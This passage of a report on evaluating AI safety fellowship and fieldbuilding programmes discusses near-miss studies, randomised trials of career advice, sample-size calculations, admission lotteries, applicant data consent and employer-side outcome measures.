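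### Near-miss studies from other fields

Research funders have used this design for years. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. It compared applicants within two places above the funding line with those within two places below it.

| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
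|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff. The early grant improved people's careers without measurably improving their research. Later grants and professorships were limited in number, so much of what the winners gained would probably otherwise have gone to other researchers. A fellowship could likewise improve its fellows' job prospects without adding anything to the field.

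The Dutch results also show that a near-miss comparison combines the benefit of winning with the harm of losing. Narrow losers were less likely to apply again, although they were no more likely to have left academia or the country. If rejection by a fellowship discourages good people from trying again, the comparison will make the fellowship look more useful than it is.

The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of all early-career applicants, 26 percent of those with funding won a later grant, compared with 15 percent of those without. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, a gap that chance could explain. The direction matches the Dutch result, but most of the overall gap came from differences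 between the applicants. The Research on Research Institute, which helped to carry out the study, still presents the effect as confirmed in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*.

The same study re-examined a claim that early rejection makes researchers stronger. Rejected applicants who later reapplied had published more influential work in the meantime than funded ones, probably because less successful rejected applicants had stopped applying. An AI safety programme would make the same mistake if it compared the research of only those fellows and near-misses who are still in the field.

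*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) examined a programme that looks more like a fellowship. Start-Up Chile gave young companies about $40,000 and a shared office for six months. Participants were about six percentage points more likely than rejected applicants to raise money afterwards. But when the researchers used regression discontinuity on the ranking of 3,258 applicants, they found no clear effect on fundraising, staff numbers or survival.

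That doesn't prove the money and office were useless, because the programme did not follow its ranking strictly. Scoring above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. The effect of taking part is the jump in outcomes at the cutoff divided by the jump in participation, so a two-point jump in outcomes would mean an effect of 2 ÷ 0.16 = 12.5 points. Dividing also magnifies random error about sixfold. A study of MATS would have a similar problem, because its mentors' research streams make the final choice and don't simply follow the central score.

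About a fifth of the companies that competed for extra support won it. The support consisted of monthly half-hour meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, along with introductions and publicity. For companies near the cutoff, it raised the chance of getting more investment by 21 percentage points and doubled the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8. These results rest on only 59 supported companies, and two of the six main findings lost statistical significance when Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee left out a single company. Leatherbee also sat on the programme's advisory board. Still, the results suggest that a fellowship should test its mentoring separately from its stipend and desk.

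Training can also change what people work on for decades. *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) followed 3,075 doctors who applied to a research training programme at the US National Institutes of Health during the Vietnam War. It compared participants with applicants who passed the first screening but were not admitted, adjusting for differences in their records. Participants were twice as likely to take a research-focused job after training. Interviewers may have noticed qualities that the records didn't show, so this is weaker evidence than a sharp admissions cutoff would give. Many applicants also had an unusual motive, because a place in the programme counted as military service.

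### Two randomised trials of career advice

Random assignment prevents systematic hidden differences between the groups. A programme first decides which applicants it would accept, then draws lots for the places. On average, the winners and losers will be equally talented and motivated, so any later difference between them is due either to the programme or to chance.

Animal Advocacy Careers ran two such trials and published its plans for both in advance. In one, it invited 68 of 134 applicants to a one-hour advising call. In the other, it invited 161 of 321 applicants to a nine-week online course. It emailed the rest to apologise that it couldn't offer them the service. Six months after they applied, it asked all the applicants about their attitudes, career plans, recent career steps and expected impact.

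The people it had invited to a call reported more steps, and the share who had found a new role they thought would help animals was roughly 10 percentage points higher. They also rated their expected impact about a quarter of a point higher on the answer scale. Among people invited to the course, the share who reported small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 percentage points higher. Neither service clearly changed attitudes.

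However, more people in the control groups failed to answer the second survey, which could make a service with no effect appear to work. Suppose that 30 of 100 people in each group change their plans. Half of the control group reply, including 15 of the 30 who changed their plans. In the invited group, 27 of the 30 who changed their plans reply because they are grateful for the call, but only 35 of the other 70 do. The survey then finds changes among 27 of 62 invited respondents (44 percent) and 15 of 50 control respondents (30 percent).

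David Reinstein, who had commented on drafts of the study, thought the dropout was serious enough that nobody could be confident the services had worked. The people who remained in the two groups differed in ways that the services could not have caused. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of about the same size, but none was statistically significant. The trials are therefore consistent with either a useful effect or no effect.

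Animal Advocacy Careers also checked participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and considered the results promising. This check doesn't depend on who answers a survey, but a year is a short time to change careers, and somebody had to judge how good each job was. Reinstein suggested continuing the LinkedIn checks with a rater who didn't know which group each person was in, and paying participants enough to get them to answer another survey.

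When Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) advertised the course again, it told applicants that the course had "an unusually strong body of evidence as online courses go". That may be true, since few such courses have a control group. But the organisation also said the evidence showed that the course helped people change their plans and find relevant jobs, which is more than the reanalysis supports.

### How many people a study needs

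Small groups differ by luck. Suppose half of all near-miss applicants go on to work in AI safety, and a fellowship makes no difference. In a comparison of 60 fellows with 60 near-misses, the two groups would still differ by more than 18 percentage points about one time in 20. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if luck would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20, and they try to include enough people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The number needed in each group is roughly:

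*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of fellows who enter the field, *p*₂ is the share of near-misses who do, and 7.85 comes from the two standards just described. If *p*₂ is 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Share of fellows who enter the field | Effect | People needed in each group | Cohorts of 60 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 points | 55 | 1 |
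| 70% | 20 points | 90 | 2 |
| 60% | 10 points | 385 | 7 |
| 55% | 5 points | 1,560 | 26 |

A study of one cohort of 60 fellows and 60 near-misses can reliably detect only an effect of about 24 percentage points or more. The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became researchers because of the camp. If a fellowship had a true effect of ten points, the study would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it. A typical result would be a ten-point gain, with a margin of error running from an eight-point loss to a 28-point gain. That result would not prove that the fellowship had failed.

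There are many rejected applicants, so a study could follow more of them to detect slightly smaller effects. With 240 in the comparison group, the smallest effect that a study of 60 fellows could reliably detect falls from 24 points to 19. But the extra applicants come from further below the cutoff and resemble the fellows less.

A regression discontinuity study needs even more people, because it has to estimate where each group's fitted line meets the cutoff as well as each group's average. If scores are spread evenly and the lines are straight, it needs about four times as many people. Detecting a ten-point effect would then take roughly 1,540 on each side of the cutoff. MATS made about 120 offers for the summer of 2026, so reaching 1,540 offers would take about 13 rounds of that size.

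Programmes that aim to save people time could measure how many months they save instead of counting placements. If the time people take to find their first job in the field has a standard deviation of nine months, a study with two groups of 60 could detect an average saving of about 4.6 months. That is still a large effect, given that only 10 percent of fellows in the MATS alumni survey said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

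Small programmes would therefore have to pool their data and agree on what counts as a job in AI safety and when to check whether participants have one. The pooled average couldn't show which programmes worked best. Publishing the definitions and method beforehand would stop anyone from choosing whichever measure looked best. It would also help if an outsider ran the analysis, because a programme that did it privately could choose not to publish a bad result.

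### Whether to hold a lottery

A study of past applicants costs little and does not affect current fellows. Admission lotteries are more controversial. In the discussion that followed the audit, a commenter with experience of global health research suggested that MATS select randomly from its best applicants for one round. He wrote that global health funders would want stronger evidence than a survey of participants before spending millions.

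Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the drawbacks would be too great. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so every cohort matters, and a slightly worse fellow could waste a top mentor's time. The mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and some might leave if MATS overruled them. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. Another commenter opposed any spending on evaluation and said programmes would do better to hire a good manager to keep improving them.

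The impact a programme loses by using a lottery depends on how well it can rank applicants near the cutoff. Suppose a fellowship with 60 places fills 40 as usual and draws lots for the other 20 among the next 40 applicants. If the lower half of those 40 applicants would achieve 90 percent as much as the upper half, the lottery replaces about ten stronger people with ten weaker ones, and the fellowship loses the equivalent of one fellow's work.

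We would learn almost nothing from one such lottery, because it compares only 20 people with 20 others. But Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 programmes to train at least 2,000 research fellows in 2026. If all 20 held a lottery of this size, the combined groups would have 400 people each, enough to detect a ten-point effect. The field would lose about 20 fellows' worth of work in total, or 1 percent of the year's output. That loss would be worthwhile if there were a 5 percent chance that the results would let funders spend the next year's money 20 percent better.

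This calculation favours a lottery only if the results arrive in time to be used. If the people who will decide the outcome are already in the field, Kidd is right that the study would come too late. With three years left, a trial that takes two years to produce results could still improve one year of spending, while an analysis of cohorts from 2023 to 2025 could start improving decisions within months. Kidd also doubted that the results would change much, since other ways of building the field have plenty of money too. The global health commenter thought the results could at least show how a programme helps, for instance by finding people more jobs but not better ones.

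MATS could run a lottery without overruling mentors. A mentor who can't decide between two applicants could submit both names and let MATS toss a coin, and the most sought-after mentors could opt out. Losing a lottery may feel unfair to someone who would otherwise have got in. Programmes should announce the lottery before people apply, and one commenter proposed giving the losers a certificate to show that they had qualified.

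Some applicants who don't get a place would join another fellowship instead, as they do now. The trial would then measure what a place at one programme adds when others are available, which is smaller than the effect of having fellowships at all.

### Using applicants' data

Fellowship applicants provide information so that the programme can decide whether to accept them, and studying their careers years later is a different purpose. The auditor advised programmes either to ask past applicants for fresh consent or to document a legitimate-interests assessment, which under European and British data protection law weighs an organisation's reasons for using data against people's privacy. The analyst should work with codes instead of names and report nothing about individuals.

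Asking applicants for consent after they hear the result could recreate the problem in the animal advocacy trials, because rejected applicants have less reason to say yes. A tick-box on the application form is better, since people answer before they know the result. The programme should make clear that refusing won't affect their chances of being accepted.

Public sources such as LinkedIn and conference papers can provide most of the outcome data. Researchers studying Start-Up Chile could search the web for every applicant, whereas only 9 percent answered their survey. Public profiles miss people who do sensitive government work or rarely update their pages. If fellows keep better profiles than near-misses do, the fellowship will seem to have placed more people than it has.

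Programmes can pool results without sharing applicants' files. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, each funder extracted its own data with the same script and shared only totals and averages of each applicant's publications. Fellowships could do something similar, perhaps through Kairos's Talent Commons, if applicants have agreed to that use.

### Why participants' careers are not enough

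Even a perfect study of participants can't show that organisations gained anything. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for 60 vacancies. Employers would have hired 30 from each group without the fellowship, but with it they hire 40 fellows and 20 near-misses. The study would correctly show that fellows are 20 percentage points more likely than near-misses to get a job, but employers would have filled 60 posts either way. They gain only if the fellows do better work than the people they displaced, or if hiring takes less time.

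A study of careers can also understate the effect. When an operations lead moves from one think tank to another, the study records no effect, even if the move frees senior researchers to supervise more people.

A fieldbuilder has to compare organisations to measure this effect. If 24 organisations want help from an operations specialist and the fieldbuilder can serve only 12 at a time, it can draw lots to decide which go first. The other 12 serve as the control group for six months and then get the same help. The French recruitment trial and the American trial with charities both used this kind of delay. A delay is easier to defend than a permanent refusal, because some organisations would have had to wait anyway.

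With 24 organisations, the trial can detect only large effects. If the time that senior researchers spend on administration varies between organisations with a standard deviation of four hours a week, the trial could reliably detect a saving of at least about 4.6 hours a week. Measuring everyone's time before the help starts would make the estimate more precise. If an organisation's earlier figure has a correlation of 0.8 with its later one, the smallest detectable saving falls to about 2.7 hours.

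Organisations waiting for help may put off hiring because they know it is coming, which would make the help look more effective than it is. They may also lose staff to the organisations that are helped first. If a helped organisation recruits a manager from a waiting one, the gap between them grows by two managers while the field gains none. The fieldbuilder should therefore record where each recruit came from and whether the old employer could replace them.

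### What employers could measure

**Time to fill a post** is the simplest measure for a recruitment service. The service could take a list of vacancies, help with a random half and count how many days every vacancy stays open. The count must include searches that employers abandon, because otherwise a service that fails to fill the hardest posts could look fast. An employer can also fill a post sooner by accepting a weaker candidate, so the service should ask a year later whether the employer would hire that person again. If the vacancies it helped with stayed open as long as the others, the service probably isn't supplying what employers lack.

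**The gap between the first and second candidate** measures how replaceable a hire is. The auditor proposed asking hiring managers, at the moment of hiring, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the chosen person had not applied. Managers may exaggerate the gap because they have just chosen one candidate over the other. Researchers could check this by comparing second choices who got the job after the first choice declined with first choices in similar posts. If both groups do equally well, recruiters who find the best candidate are adding little.

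**Senior staff hours freed** could be measured with short time diaries, since people often misjudge how they spend their time. Researchers would keep the diaries for one randomly chosen week each month. The diaries should also record hours of research and supervision, because a new operations lead may only replace administrative work with meetings with the operations lead. If administration falls by five hours but neither research nor supervision rises, the organisation has not gained the capacity that the theory predicts.

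**Staff retention** should improve if better management makes jobs more bearable. Overall retention is an imperfect measure, because people may stay only for lack of other options, and some departures are good for the field or the organisation. A researcher might leave to start a new organisation, or a capable new manager might dismiss someone who should have left long ago. Counting only the departures of people the employer wanted to keep is more informative. An organisation of ten might lose one such person a year, so only a study that pools many organisations could detect a change. If these losses did not fall across the pooled organisations, that would count against the claim that management support prevents the loss of experienced staff.

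**Blind ratings of research output** would come closest to measuring what funders want. Outside researchers would rate a random sample of each organisation's work without being told who wrote it or which organisations had received help. They will still recognise some of it. The *TASTE* study suggests that even experienced researchers often disagree about which projects are worthwhile, so each piece needs several raters. An organisation that grows should also produce more, so the comparison has to account for the extra staff and money, including the time of the specialist who helped. Think tanks would need a different test, perhaps with former officials rating how useful their briefings are.

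Time freed for research might take two years to result in a finished paper, so an early null result would mean little. If the helped organisations spent many more hours on research for two years and still produced no more good work than the others, then lack of time was not what limited their output. They might have lacked good ideas or people who could tell which ideas were good, and hiring another operations lead would not fix that.
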